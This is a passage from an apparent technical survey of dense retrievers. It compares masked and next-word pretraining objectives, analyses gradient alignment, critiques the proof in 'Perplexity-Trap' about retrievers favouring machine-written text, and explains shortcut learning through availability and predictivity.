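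Weller and colleagues also continued each finished model on the opposite objective for 50 billion more tokens (again a third of that at the largest size). They then fine-tuned all four versions on MS MARCO, trying four learning rates. The scores are NDCG@10, times 100, on MS MARCO's development queries:

| Parameters | MLM | Next-word | Next-word, then MLM | MLM, then next-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
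| 17 million | 30.9 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 28.5 |
| 32 million | 35.1 | 32.9 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| 68 million | 38.2 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| 150 million | 40.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 37.6 |
| 400 million | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 39.7 |
| 1 billion | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 40.8 |

MLM models score 1.7 to 2.3 points higher than next-word models at every size. The 400-million-parameter MLM model even outscores the billion-parameter next-word model, though the larger model had less training. The choice of pretraining objective therefore still affects the retriever after fine-tuning on half a million queries.

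In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with less text and more repeated runs. They trained 38 models on up to about 150 billion tokens, with 100 billion as the standard amount, and fine-tuned each one at six learning rates with five random seeds. Every model used two-sided attention during fine-tuning, so the next-word models had to adapt to a new attention pattern as well as a new task. At 610 million parameters, MLM with 40 per cent of tokens masked averaged 79.6 on three retrieval datasets, and next-word prediction averaged 76.2. At a billion parameters, the scores were 80.0 and 78.7.

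Most of that gap comes from MLDR, a dataset of long documents. At 610 million parameters, MLM led by 7.1 points on MLDR, but by only 1.8 on MS MARCO and 1.2 on Natural Questions. At a billion parameters, the next-word model was slightly ahead on Natural Questions. The test was easier than Ettin's because the retrievers searched only labeled documents. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps.

The advantage of MLM also depends on when training stops. After 5,000 of the 42,000 pretraining steps, next-word prediction led by 65.2 to 54.5, and MLM overtook it only at around 20,000. This fits the fact that next-word prediction makes more predictions per text, since MLM predicts only the masked tokens. The masking rate also affects the result. At a billion parameters, MLM scored 82.0 with half the tokens masked and 79.2 with a fifth masked, a wider gap than the one between next-word prediction and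 MLM at 40 per cent. A study that tests only one masking rate could therefore easily misjudge how much the two objectives differ.

### Changing the objective partway

The two studies seem to disagree about whether continuing with MLM can make up for starting with next-word prediction. Weller and colleagues conclude that it can't. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues find that it can. After 22,000 more steps of MLM, their next-word model reached 80.7 on retrieval, while an MLM model with the same extra training reached 80.5, a difference well within the error margins.

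The two studies used almost the same amount of extra training. The smaller study's 22,000 steps, at about 2.36 million tokens each, come to 52 billion tokens, against Ettin's 50 billion. That was about half as much text as in the smaller study's original pretraining, but only 2.5 per cent as much as in Ettin's. Weller and colleagues suspect that the smaller study's result comes from its small data budget, since next-word prediction learns from every token and so has an advantage when data is limited.

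For retrieval, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In Ettin, briefly switching next-word models to MLM closed between 65 per cent and all of the gap, depending on model size. The extra text can't be the main reason, because MLM models switched to next-word prediction got the same text and ended up level with or slightly below the pure next-word models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also divided a fixed budget of 42,000 steps between the two objectives, with next-word prediction first. The scores were 79.8, 79.7 and 79.9 when MLM got the last quarter, half and three quarters of training, and 79.6 when it got all of it.

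Retrieval accuracy seems to depend much more on the last objective before fine-tuning than on the one that took up most of pretraining. Attention may explain part of this. Each Ettin model probably entered fine-tuning with the attention pattern of its latest objective. If so, switching objectives let the next-word models use the words to the right, which alone could have improved accuracy. Neither study separates the effect of attention from that of the objective. This finding about accuracy also may not extend to every inherited feature, since a model can quickly gain a new ability and still keep features from earlier training.

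### Dream and LLaDA

A 2026 comparison of much larger models suggested that next-word pretraining may help. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked positions, several at a time, with attention in both directions. One such model, Dream (7 billion parameters), started from the next-word model Qwen2.5 and was then trained to fill in masks. Another, LLaDA (8 billion), was trained to fill in masks from the start.

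Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DiffRetriever*, turned both into retrievers in two ways. DiffEmbed, an existing method, averages the vectors of all the tokens. DiffRetriever, their own, asks the model for a few words that represent the text, appends masked positions where those words would go, and uses the vectors at those positions. The fine-tuning recipe was the same throughout. Average NDCG@10 on seven BEIR datasets was:

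| Method | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| DiffRetriever, untuned | 0.476 | 0.539 |
| DiffRetriever, fine-tuned | 0.671 | 0.645 |
| DiffEmbed, untuned | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| DiffEmbed, fine-tuned | 0.638 | 0.595 |

With DiffRetriever, LLaDA is ahead of Dream before fine-tuning but behind it afterward. Wang and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that Dream may have inherited representations from next-word prediction that suit contrastive fine-tuning better. Their experiment doesn't test this, because Dream and LLaDA differ in training data and architecture as well as in their starting point. With DiffEmbed, Dream was already ahead before fine-tuning.

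Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation. PromptReps, a method for ordinary next-word models, scored 0.664 with Qwen2.5 and 0.655 with Llama 3 after fine-tuning. Both backbones learned by next-word prediction, so something else about Qwen2.5, perhaps its training text, may make models derived from it transfer well. The matched studies also give the conjecture little support. In those studies, models trained first with next-word prediction and then with masks retrieved about as accurately as models trained with masks throughout, though all of them were less than a seventh of the size.

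Dream and Qwen2.5 are a better-controlled pair in the same study because they share an architecture and starting weights. Before fine-tuning, Dream averaged 0.331 and Qwen2.5 averaged 0.441, using one vector per text from the hidden states plus word scores from the output layer. After fine-tuning, using the vectors alone, they averaged 0.654 and 0.657. The change in scoring makes the two gaps hard to compare exactly, but the large difference in accuracy between the backbones had almost disappeared once they were fine-tuned as retrievers.

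### Accuracy and unintended preferences

The main results of all six papers are accuracy scores. They show that pretraining affects how well a retriever works, but not that it determines which of two equally relevant documents the retriever ranks higher. A retriever could rank a machine-written paraphrase of each MS MARCO passage above the human original and lose nothing on the benchmark, because the paraphrases aren't in the collection. Two retrievers with the same NDCG could have very different amounts of source bias.

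Weller and colleagues tested the Ettin backbones for one unintended preference by having them fill in pronouns in sentences about people's occupations. The sentences were split evenly between occupations with a male stereotypical pronoun and those with a female one. The MLM models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the next-word models, though both kinds leaned towards male ones. Because the models in each pair were trained on the same text, the difference must have come from the objective or the attention pattern. The result doesn't show whether this difference would survive fine-tuning or affect rankings.

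The Ettin suite would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. Someone could fine-tune both members of each pair on MS MARCO, then test how often each retriever ranks a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. If that rate differed between the members of a pair, pretraining would have to be part of the cause, although the attention pattern might be responsible rather than the objective.

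If both retrievers had the same preference for predictable text, the result would be harder to interpret. MLM and next-word prediction both train a model to predict likely words, so both could lead to that preference. The MS MARCO labels, which both retrievers would share, could also produce it. Ettin's 236 saved checkpoints for each model make it possible to fine-tune retrievers from early and late points in pretraining and test whether the preference grows. Later checkpoints would also make more accurate retrievers, so the comparison would have to account for the difference in accuracy.

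## When the gradients of two objectives agree

Word prediction and retrieval have different losses, but both are used to train the same network, and a change to the network that lowers one loss may also lower the other. The most detailed explanation of source bias as inherited from pretraining relies on this idea, which is a claim about gradients. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each adjustable number in the network, and moving those numbers slightly against their slopes lowers the loss.

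Write $x$ for the numbers, and suppose that a small step of size $\eta$ lowers a loss $L_1$, so that $x$ becomes $x' = x - \eta\,\nabla L_1$. To first order, another loss $L_2$ then becomes

$$L_2(x') \approx L_2(x) - \eta\,\nabla L_2\cdot\nabla L_1 .$$

A small gradient step on $L_1$ also lowers $L_2$ if the inner product $\nabla L_2\cdot\nabla L_1$ is positive, which is called gradient alignment. For example, if the gradients are (1, 2) and (3, −1), their inner product is 1, so a gradient step with step size $\eta = 0.01$ on either loss lowers the other by about 0.01. This approximation leaves out terms in $\eta^2$, so alignment at one point doesn't guarantee that training on one loss will keep lowering the other over many steps.

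### Weights and document vectors

$x$ can be the network's weights or the vectors of one document. When $x$ is the weights, alignment means that training on one loss helps with the other. When $x$ is a document's vectors, the weights stay fixed, and alignment means that shifting the vectors to make the document's words more predictable also raises its score. Source bias depends on the document's vectors, because the retriever is already trained and only the text differs.

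Alignment in one doesn't guarantee alignment in the other. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two gradients in a single token's vector, and let $J$ hold the slopes of that vector with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the inner product in the weights is

$$(J^\top g_1)\cdot(J^\top g_2) = g_1^\top\, JJ^\top g_2 .$$

If the gradients with respect to the vector are $g_1 = (2,-1)$ and $g_2 = (1,1)$, their inner product is 1. If $JJ^\top$ triples the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged, the inner product of the gradients with respect to the weights is $2 - 3 = -1$.

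### Fine-tuning as a kernel

For the weights, there is a useful theory of how training on one example affects another. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when it describes fine-tuned language models. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an input $x$. A step of gradient descent on a training example $x'$ changes that output by about

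$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x'),$$

where $\chi$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for $x'$, and the gradients in $K$, the neural tangent kernel, are those of the pretrained network. This requires the output to change in proportion to the weights, and the gradients to stay roughly as they were before fine-tuning. If both hold, the pretrained weights determine which examples affect each other, while the fine-tuning labels determine in which direction.

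In a retriever, $f$ is the score of a query-document pair. In the earlier InfoNCE example with the Sauron passage and two negatives, the slopes were −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. One training step therefore changes the score of some other pair $x$ by about

$$\Delta s(x) \approx \eta\,\big[\,0.335\,K(x,x^+) - 0.245\,K(x,x_1^-) - 0.090\,K(x,x_2^-)\,\big].$$

If the new document is very predictable, and this adds the same amount to its kernel value with all three training pairs, the three contributions cancel, since 0.335 − 0.245 − 0.090 = 0. Predictability raises the new document's score only if it makes the document resemble positives more than negatives. So even if the network learned to represent predictability during pretraining, whether predictability raises a document's score can still depend on the labels.

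Malladi and colleagues tested this picture on classification rather than retrieval. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, phrasing each task as filling in a blank. For a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a hidden word, then compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A kernel built from the pretrained model's gradients did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of them fine-tuning itself behaved as the theory predicts. The criteria were fairly lenient, since the linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

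When Malladi and colleagues replaced the blank with a new classifier on the marker token's vector, the kernel fell up to 16 points short of fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points. Retriever training is closer to this case because it has no blank to fill, and it often uses half a million queries. Their theory also requires a pretrained model that can nearly do the task already, whereas plain BERT is a poor retriever. The kernel probably describes the first steps of a retriever's fine-tuning better than the whole of it.

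Whether a step on one loss also lowers another depends partly on the optimiser. Most developers train with Adam, whose early steps, as Malladi and colleagues note, depend mainly on the signs of the gradient's components. If one loss has gradient (1, −2) and another has gradient (3, 1), their inner product is 1, so a small ordinary gradient step on the second loss lowers the first. A small step based on signs replaces (3, 1) with (1, 1), which makes the inner product −1, so the first loss rises.

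Gradient alignment in weight space may also be weak when fine-tuning begins. The gradient of the pretraining loss is zero at an exact minimum, so its inner product with any other gradient is also zero. In practice, pretraining stops before reaching an exact minimum, but by then the backbone's average gradient on pretraining text is small.

### When a more predictable word raises the score

In a document's vectors, the condition for alignment is simple enough to derive in full. Leaving out its small extra layer, the MLM head turns the dot products of a token's vector $h$ with the stored output vectors $w_i$ into probabilities $p_i$, using the softmax formula given earlier for reading vectors as words. The loss is $-\log p_t$ if the actual token is $t$. Now let a retriever average the document's $T$ token vectors and take the dot product with the query's averaged vector $q$. This token then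 contributes $q\cdot h/T$ to the score. Treating the negative of the score as the retrieval loss, the gradients are

$$\nabla_h L_{\text{MLM}} = E_p[w] - w_t, \qquad \nabla_h L_{\text{ret}} = -\frac{q}{T},$$

where $E_p[w] = \sum_i p_i w_i$ is the average output vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Their inner product is

$$\frac{1}{T}\; q\cdot\big(w_t - E_p[w]\big).$$

The gradients agree if the query's dot product with the actual token's output vector is larger than its average dot product with the output vectors of the tokens the model predicted, which the algebra does not guarantee.

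Every case can occur with a vocabulary of three tokens and two-dimensional vectors. Let the output vectors be (0.816, 0), (−0.408, 0.707) and (−0.408, −0.707), and let the token's vector be $h = (1, 0)$. The model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19, so $E_p[w]$ is about (0.36, 0).

| Actual token | Query vector | $q\cdot(w_t - E_p[w])$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +0.45 |
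| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −0.77 |

If the actual token is the one the model favours and the query points the same way, making the token more predictable raises the score. If the query is at right angles, the score doesn't change. If the actual token is token 2, making it more predictable requires moving the vector away from the query, which lowers the score.

When the query points along the token's own vector, the condition has a neat form. Since $h\cdot w_i$ is $\log p_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every token,

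$$h\cdot\big(w_t - E_p[w]\big) = H(p) - (-\log p_t),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy, is the average loss if tokens occur exactly as often as the model predicts. In the example, the entropy is 0.92 and the losses are 0.46 for token 1 and 1.69 for token 2, which gives +0.45 and −0.77 again. The gradients agree on tokens whose loss is below the entropy and conflict on tokens whose loss is above it.

If tokens occur as often as the model predicts, the inner product averages to zero for any fixed query. In the example, the two terms have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes ($0.63 \times 0.45$ and $0.37 \times 0.77$ are both about 0.285), so they cancel. The gradients therefore align consistently only if something moves the average away from zero. Relevant queries might do this, because they tend to share words with the document, which makes $q\cdot w_t$ large. Machine-written text might too, because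 language models often choose likelier words than they would by sampling at random from their probabilities. Both explanations are guesses until someone computes the inner product over real queries and documents.

Even a positive inner product doesn't guarantee that a more predictable rewrite gets a higher score, because rewriting a passage doesn't move its vectors straight along the gradient. For token 1 and the query (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is +0.27, but a rewrite that moves the token's vector by (0.1, −0.2) lowers both the MLM loss, by about 0.04, and the score, by 0.1. To rule out such cases, the two gradients would have to point in exactly the same direction.

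### The theorem and its conditions

That stronger relation is what Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, set out to prove. They take a retriever that averages its token vectors, each of length one, and use $L_2 = -\,q\cdot d$ as the retrieval loss, where $q$ and $d$ are the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant document. To simplify the MLM head, they replace the softmax with linear normalisation,

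$$p_i = \frac{h\cdot w_i}{k}, \qquad k = \sum_i h\cdot w_i ,$$

and assume that every $h\cdot w_i$ is positive. According to their Theorem 1, the gradients at each token vector $h_l$ then satisfy

$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\lambda k_l}{T(1-k_l)}\,\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial h_l},$$

with $L_1$ the MLM loss, and with a positive multiplier. Any small change to the vectors that made all the document's tokens more predictable would then raise its score.

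The theorem has three conditions. One, representation collinearity, requires the query's vector to be a positive multiple of the relevant document's vector, $q = \lambda d$. Wang and colleagues defend this as a long-standing assumption of search by vector similarity, and point out that contrastive training pulls relevant pairs together. The condition is reasonable as an approximation, but if it held exactly, the vectors of all queries relevant to the same document would point in the same direction, and those queries would produce the same ranking.

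The semi-orthogonality condition is $WW^\top = I$, where the columns of $W$ are the output vectors. Wang and colleagues say they need it to make the mathematics tractable. They add that a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular vectors, though training may not produce them. For BERT's head, ignoring its nonlinear part, they report that the overall size of $WW^\top$ is about 50 times that of its diagonal. The ratio would be 1 if the condition held, but they take the result as support for it.

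Encoder-decoder cooperation means that the pretrained MLM head can still recover the document's tokens from the fine-tuned retriever's vectors. This assumption is easier to defend. Fine-tuning usually starts with a very small learning rate, around 0.00001, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned retrievers still had fairly low perplexity with the pretrained head attached. Ram and colleagues were also able to read words from DPR's vectors, which suggests that much of the correspondence between vectors and tokens survives fine-tuning. But these results support approximate cooperation, whereas the proof uses an exact equation.

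Two corollaries connect the theorem to search. In Corollary 1, a human-written document and its machine-written version are both relevant to a query, and every token in the machine version has the lower loss. A first-order expansion then gives the machine version the higher score. Under Corollary 2, if two retrievers are fine-tuned from the same backbone, the better language model also ranks better. Wang and colleagues combine the two corollaries into a trade-off in which better language modelling makes retrieval more accurate but increases source bias.

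### Errors in the proof

The proof contains several errors, two of which cancel. Wang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of $(p - y)W^\top$ in the MLM gradient, where $y$ is the vector with a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, but differentiating the cross-entropy loss with a softmax gives a plus sign. They also conclude that $k$ is less than 1 by applying an inequality for averages to a sum over the vocabulary. A sum of positive numbers is at least the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the length of $h$ under the theorem's assumptions, so $k$ is at least 1.

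For example, let the output vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which satisfy $WW^\top = I$, and let $h = (0.8, 0.6)$. Then $k = 1.4$, but the bound in the proof would be 0.71. Correcting the sign replaces the theorem's $1 - k$ with $k - 1$ in the multiplier, which is still positive when $k > 1$.

The change from softmax to linear normalisation does more damage. Doubling $h$ doubles every $h\cdot w_i$ and leaves the linear probabilities as they were. The MLM loss therefore doesn't change along $h$, and its gradient must be perpendicular to $h$. Wang and colleagues keep the softmax's derivative after removing the softmax, and so get a gradient that points along $h$. The correct gradient is

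$$\nabla_h L_1 = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{k} - \frac{w_t}{h\cdot w_t},$$

leaving out the averaging over tokens. In the example, with the first token as the actual one, this is (−0.54, 0.71), and its inner product with (0.8, 0.6) is zero. The theorem's retrieval gradient points along $h$, so the true inner product is zero, not positive. Keeping the softmax throughout avoids the mismatch, but then the condition is $q\cdot(w_t - E_p[w]) > 0$ again, which can fail. In the case above where the inner product was −0.77, the output vectors are semi-orthogonal and the query is collinear with the document, and the gradients still conflict.

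Exact encoder-decoder cooperation creates another problem. If the head recovers every token with certainty, then $p = y$, and the gradient in the proof, $(p - y)W^\top$, is zero. Exact cooperation also forces $k$ to equal 1, so the theorem's multiplier divides by zero. Assuming only approximate cooperation doesn't fix the proof, which replaces $w_t$ with $h$. In the example, the difference between them has length 0.63, which is larger than the gradient left after the replacement, at 0.29.

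Wang and colleagues also sum the MLM gradient over all positions in the document, although a token's vector affects only the prediction at its own position. Without that sum, collinearity isn't enough to make the gradients proportional. It aligns the query with the document's average vector, but proportional gradients would require the query to align with each token's vector separately.

Corollary 1 has further gaps. The document enters the MLM loss twice, as the input that produces the vectors and as the list of correct answers. Replacing "sideways" with "down" changes both, but the expansion in the corollary accounts for only the change in the vectors. The expansion also treats a whole rewrite as a small step and pairs up the tokens of the two versions, which usually differ in number. In the formula for the MLM loss, the encoder receives the complete, unmasked document, so the loss measures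 how well the head can recover words the encoder has already seen, whereas perplexity measures how well a model predicts words it hasn't seen.

The theorem therefore doesn't follow from its conditions. Retrievers may still favour predictable text, and Wang and colleagues' causal regression, which doesn't use the theorem, is evidence that they do. But when Xion and Nejdl reattached the head to fine-tuned retrievers, the lower-perplexity version of a passage got the higher score only about half the time.

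### What the negatives change

Even a correct proof would have covered only part of contrastive training, because the loss $-q\cdot d$ has no negatives. With token vectors of length one, this loss is lowest when every token of every text has the same vector, so the retriever can't tell documents apart. The negatives in InfoNCE prevent this. If the gradients agree on a positive, the same alignment in a negative makes them oppose each other, because training lowers the negative's score.

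To see the effect on a general preference, let $a(d)$ be a document's predictability and add $b\,a(d)$ to every score, where the weight $b$ is the strength of the preference. With a temperature of 1, the slope of InfoNCE is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_j \pi_j\, a(d_j) - a(d^+),$$

where $\pi_j$ is document $j$'s share of the softmax and the sum includes the positive. This has the same form as the MLM gradient, the predicted average minus the actual value, with documents in place of words. In the Sauron example, if all three passages are equally predictable, the slope is zero. If only the positive has $a = 1$ and the negatives have $a = 0$, the slope is −0.335 and training strengthens the preference. If only the higher-scoring negative has $a = 1$, the slope is +0.245 and training weakens it.

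Contrastive training can even remove a preference that came from pretraining. Suppose two passages match their queries equally well, one with $a = 1$ and the other with $a = 0$, and each is the positive half the time. An inherited weight of $b = 1$ gives the predictable passage a softmax probability of 0.73. The average slope is $0.73 - 0.5 = 0.23$, so training reduces $b$ until it reaches zero. An inherited preference that the labels don't support should therefore fade during fine-tuning. How quickly it fades depends on how much the candidates differ in predictability and how long training lasts.

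Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, derive the endpoint of this process. Let $m$ be a document's meaning and $a$ its artifacts, such as predictability. The score that minimises InfoNCE is

$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(m\mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(m\mid q)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(a\mid q,m)}{p_{\text{neg}}(a\mid q,m)} + C(q),$$

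where $p_{\text{pos}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ are the distributions of positives and negatives, and $C(q)$ is the same for every document. If positives and negatives with the same meaning have the same distribution of artifacts, the middle term is zero and the best score ignores artifacts. If positives are more predictable, as Huang and colleagues report for MS MARCO, the best score can include a bonus for predictability.

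The derivation assumes unlimited training data and a scoring function of any form. A real retriever can only score by taking the dot product of two vectors, and it starts from pretrained weights and trains for a limited number of steps. The formula gives the preference that the labels would eventually produce, but not how much of the backbone's preference remains when training stops.

Predictability and score are only weakly correlated overall. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and score of −0.021 to −0.033 in five retrievers trained with relevance supervision, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. But most pairs differ mainly in topic, and a small bonus for predictable text can still decide which of two passages with the same meaning ranks higher.

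### Language modelling and ranking in six retrievers

Wang and colleagues tested Corollary 2 on six retrievers. They attached the pretrained MLM head to each one, measured its average perplexity on the documents being searched, and compared this with its ranking accuracy. They report a clear correlation between lower perplexity and better ranking, with Contriever as the exception. The accuracies are NDCG@3 times 100 on DL19 (web search), TREC-COVID (biomedical research) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers). The bias column gives the average source bias over the same datasets, calculated as the NDCG of human-written text minus that of machine-written text, as a percentage of the mean of the two. A negative value means the retriever favours machine-written text.

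| Retriever | Backbone | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | BERT | 75.9 | 53.7 | 10.8 | 46.8 | −22.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa | 72.8 | 46.3 | 8.9 | 42.7 | −38.5 |
| ANCE | RoBERTa | 69.4 | 71.0 | 12.7 | 51.1 | −18.7 |
| TAS-B | DistilBERT | 75.0 | 64.0 | 15.0 | 51.3 | −41.5 |
| Contriever | BERT | 72.6 | 63.2 | 15.5 | 50.4 | −30.4 |
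| coCondenser | BERT | 75.5 | 70.9 | 13.9 | 53.5 | −31.0 |

Six models are too few to establish much. Even if the correlation were 0.9 across the five models other than Contriever, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.99, and leaving out a model after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. The order of the averages also depends heavily on TREC-COVID, which has only 50 queries. The models' scores there span almost 25 points, compared with fewer than 7 on each of the other datasets. On DL19, plain fine-tuned BERT is the most accurate of the six.

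The comparison doesn't match the corollary well either. Corollary 2 requires a shared backbone, but these retrievers are built on three different ones. RoBERTa also tokenizes text differently from BERT, so their per-token perplexities aren't on the same scale. Only three of the retrievers start from BERT, and one of those is Contriever. TAS-B and coCondenser use the marker token's vector, which the theorem doesn't cover, while Contriever averages its token vectors, as the theorem assumes. So Contriever, the exception, is one of the models that the theory should fit best.

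Other differences could also produce the correlation. coCondenser had extra pretraining on MS MARCO's passages, which DL19 searches, and this could have lowered its perplexity and improved its retrieval separately. Perplexity is also an imperfect way to compare models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that many left-to-right transformers that are confident and correct on a long enough input must make a wrong prediction on some other input, with almost no increase in perplexity. The proof doesn't cover BERT-style models, but it is a reason not to equate lower perplexity with better language modelling.

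Following a single kind of model through pretraining gives better evidence for a link between language modelling and retrieval. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' MLM backbones made much better retrievers late in pretraining than early on. But longer pretraining improves many abilities at once, so this doesn't show that aligned gradients caused the improvement. Xiao and colleagues' results for RoBERTa and DeBERTa also showed that better general language ability doesn't always help retrieval.

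The proposed trade-off between accuracy and source bias doesn't appear in the table. RoBERTa is the least accurate retriever and has the second-strongest bias, while ANCE has the weakest bias and is more accurate than three of the others. Across all six retrievers, the correlation between average accuracy and bias strength is −0.16, which is weak and in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

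## How an available feature becomes a shortcut

Source bias could be a shortcut, but a retriever that favours predictable text might also be following a sensible rule, or the test might be unfair to human-written text. Telling these possibilities apart requires a more precise definition of a shortcut.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts the rules that a network can learn by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, while the intended rule works even then. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learns to tell stars from moons in images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other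 two corners. It does well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance once position no longer predicts shape.

A retriever with a shortcut would do well on MS MARCO's held-out queries, because the same editors labelled them in the same way as the training queries. The standard benchmark therefore can't be used to detect the shortcut, though it can reveal overfitting. An overfitted retriever might have memorised which passage answers each training query, and it would do badly on the held-out ones.

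A biased test set can make a sound retriever look bad. If the machine-written versions of some test passages leave out details, a retriever that ranks them lower will seem to prefer human writing when it is only responding to content. A similar fault in the test set may explain the gender gap that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues couldn't remove by erasing gender from the vectors.

The hardest distinction is between a shortcut and a useful heuristic. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a definition that helps. It splits the input into a core feature $z_c$ and a spurious feature $z_s$, with $y$ as the correct label, and requires

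$$\text{in training: } z_s \not\perp y \mid z_c, \qquad \text{in use: } z_s \perp y \mid z_c ,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "once we know". During training, the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature gives. In use it adds none. A useful heuristic adds information in both.

### If clear writing does help readers

When two passages state the same facts, whether a preference for the clearer one is a shortcut depends on what $y$ stands for. If $y$ means "contains the answer", both passages have the same label regardless of style, so the preference is a shortcut. The preference is legitimate if $y$ means "gives readers what they need", because clarity is then part of the task. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which here means whoever runs the search engine. Tests of source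 bias compare passages with the same meaning, so they implicitly use the first definition.

Even on the second view, the retriever could give clarity too much weight. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measure a model's shortcut bias as its reliance on a feature minus the reliance of the best possible classifier. By that standard, a retriever is probably biased if it ranks a polished passage that lacks the answer above a clumsy one that contains it, even if polish has some value. Predictability is also a poor measure of clarity. A string of clichés has low perplexity but doesn't help the reader, and a precise account of a rare disease can be easy to follow despite having high perplexity.

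A heuristic can also turn into a shortcut without any change to the retriever. When people wrote nearly everything on the web, polished prose may have been a weak sign that the writer had been careful with the facts. Language models weaken that link because they can write polished prose whether or not the content is true.

### Availability and predictivity

Whether a model comes to rely on a feature seems to depend on the feature's predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the training labels, which Hermann and colleagues define as the probability that the feature and the label have the same sign. Availability is how easily the model can extract and use the feature. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure availability. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews proposed measures, including how well a linear probe can read the feature before training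 and how small a model can be and still learn it.

On this account, a retriever's pretraining sets the availability of features, because it determines which properties of text the backbone represents and how prominently. The fine-tuning data set their predictivity. But the network's architecture also affects availability, and training can change it. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks suppress features that they don't use for classification, sometimes even features that predict the label perfectly.

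A linear scorer shows how the two factors combine. Let each feature $z_j$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the scorer receive it as $x_j = a_j z_j$, where the scale $a_j$ stands for availability. The score is $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(y-s)^2$. If all the weights start at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_j = \eta\, a_j r_j, \qquad \text{so the contribution to the score is } w_j x_j = \eta\, a_j^2 r_j\, z_j ,$$

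where $r_j$ is the feature's correlation with the label. The scale appears twice because it enlarges both the gradient and the feature that the new weight multiplies.

Suppose meaning has scale 1 and correlation 0.9, and fluency has scale 3 and correlation 0.6. With $\eta = 1$, meaning contributes 0.9 per unit and fluency contributes $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$. Fluency has six times the influence, although it is the worse predictor. At this scale, fluency would contribute more than meaning with any correlation above 0.1. With a correlation of 0, it would contribute nothing at any scale.

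### When longer training removes the effect of scale

One step isn't a whole training run. Suppose that meaning and fluency have a correlation of 2/3 with each other. Fluency's correlation with the label is then exactly what it would pick up through meaning ($0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.6$), so it adds no information of its own, and the best linear scorer ignores it. With a step size of 0.05, the contributions change as follows:

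| Steps | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0 |

The scorer still relies more on fluency than on meaning after ten steps, but hardly relies on fluency after a hundred. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the general rule for squared error. The remaining error along each independent direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ is larger for directions along which the data vary more. In the example, $\lambda$ is 9.5 for one direction and 0.53 for the other, so the error along the second takes about 18 times as long to shrink by the same factor. The scorer learns to rely on meaning instead of fluency along this slower direction.

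Longer training removes the effect of scale here because the scorer is linear, the loss has a single best solution, and the weights are free to reach it. Stopping early produces something like the ten-step scorer. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, permanently disadvantages small-scale features because they need larger weights to make the same contribution. If fluency and meaning always agree in the training data, any division of influence between them fits equally well. Gradient descent from zero then gives fluency nine times the influence of meaning, and longer training doesn't change that ratio.

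Features that add information keep some influence too. If meaning and fluency were independent given the label, fluency's final contribution would be 0.16. Lim and colleagues also show that in linear networks, a feature shared by most training examples can keep a larger influence after convergence, provided the examples within each group vary.

### Tests on language models

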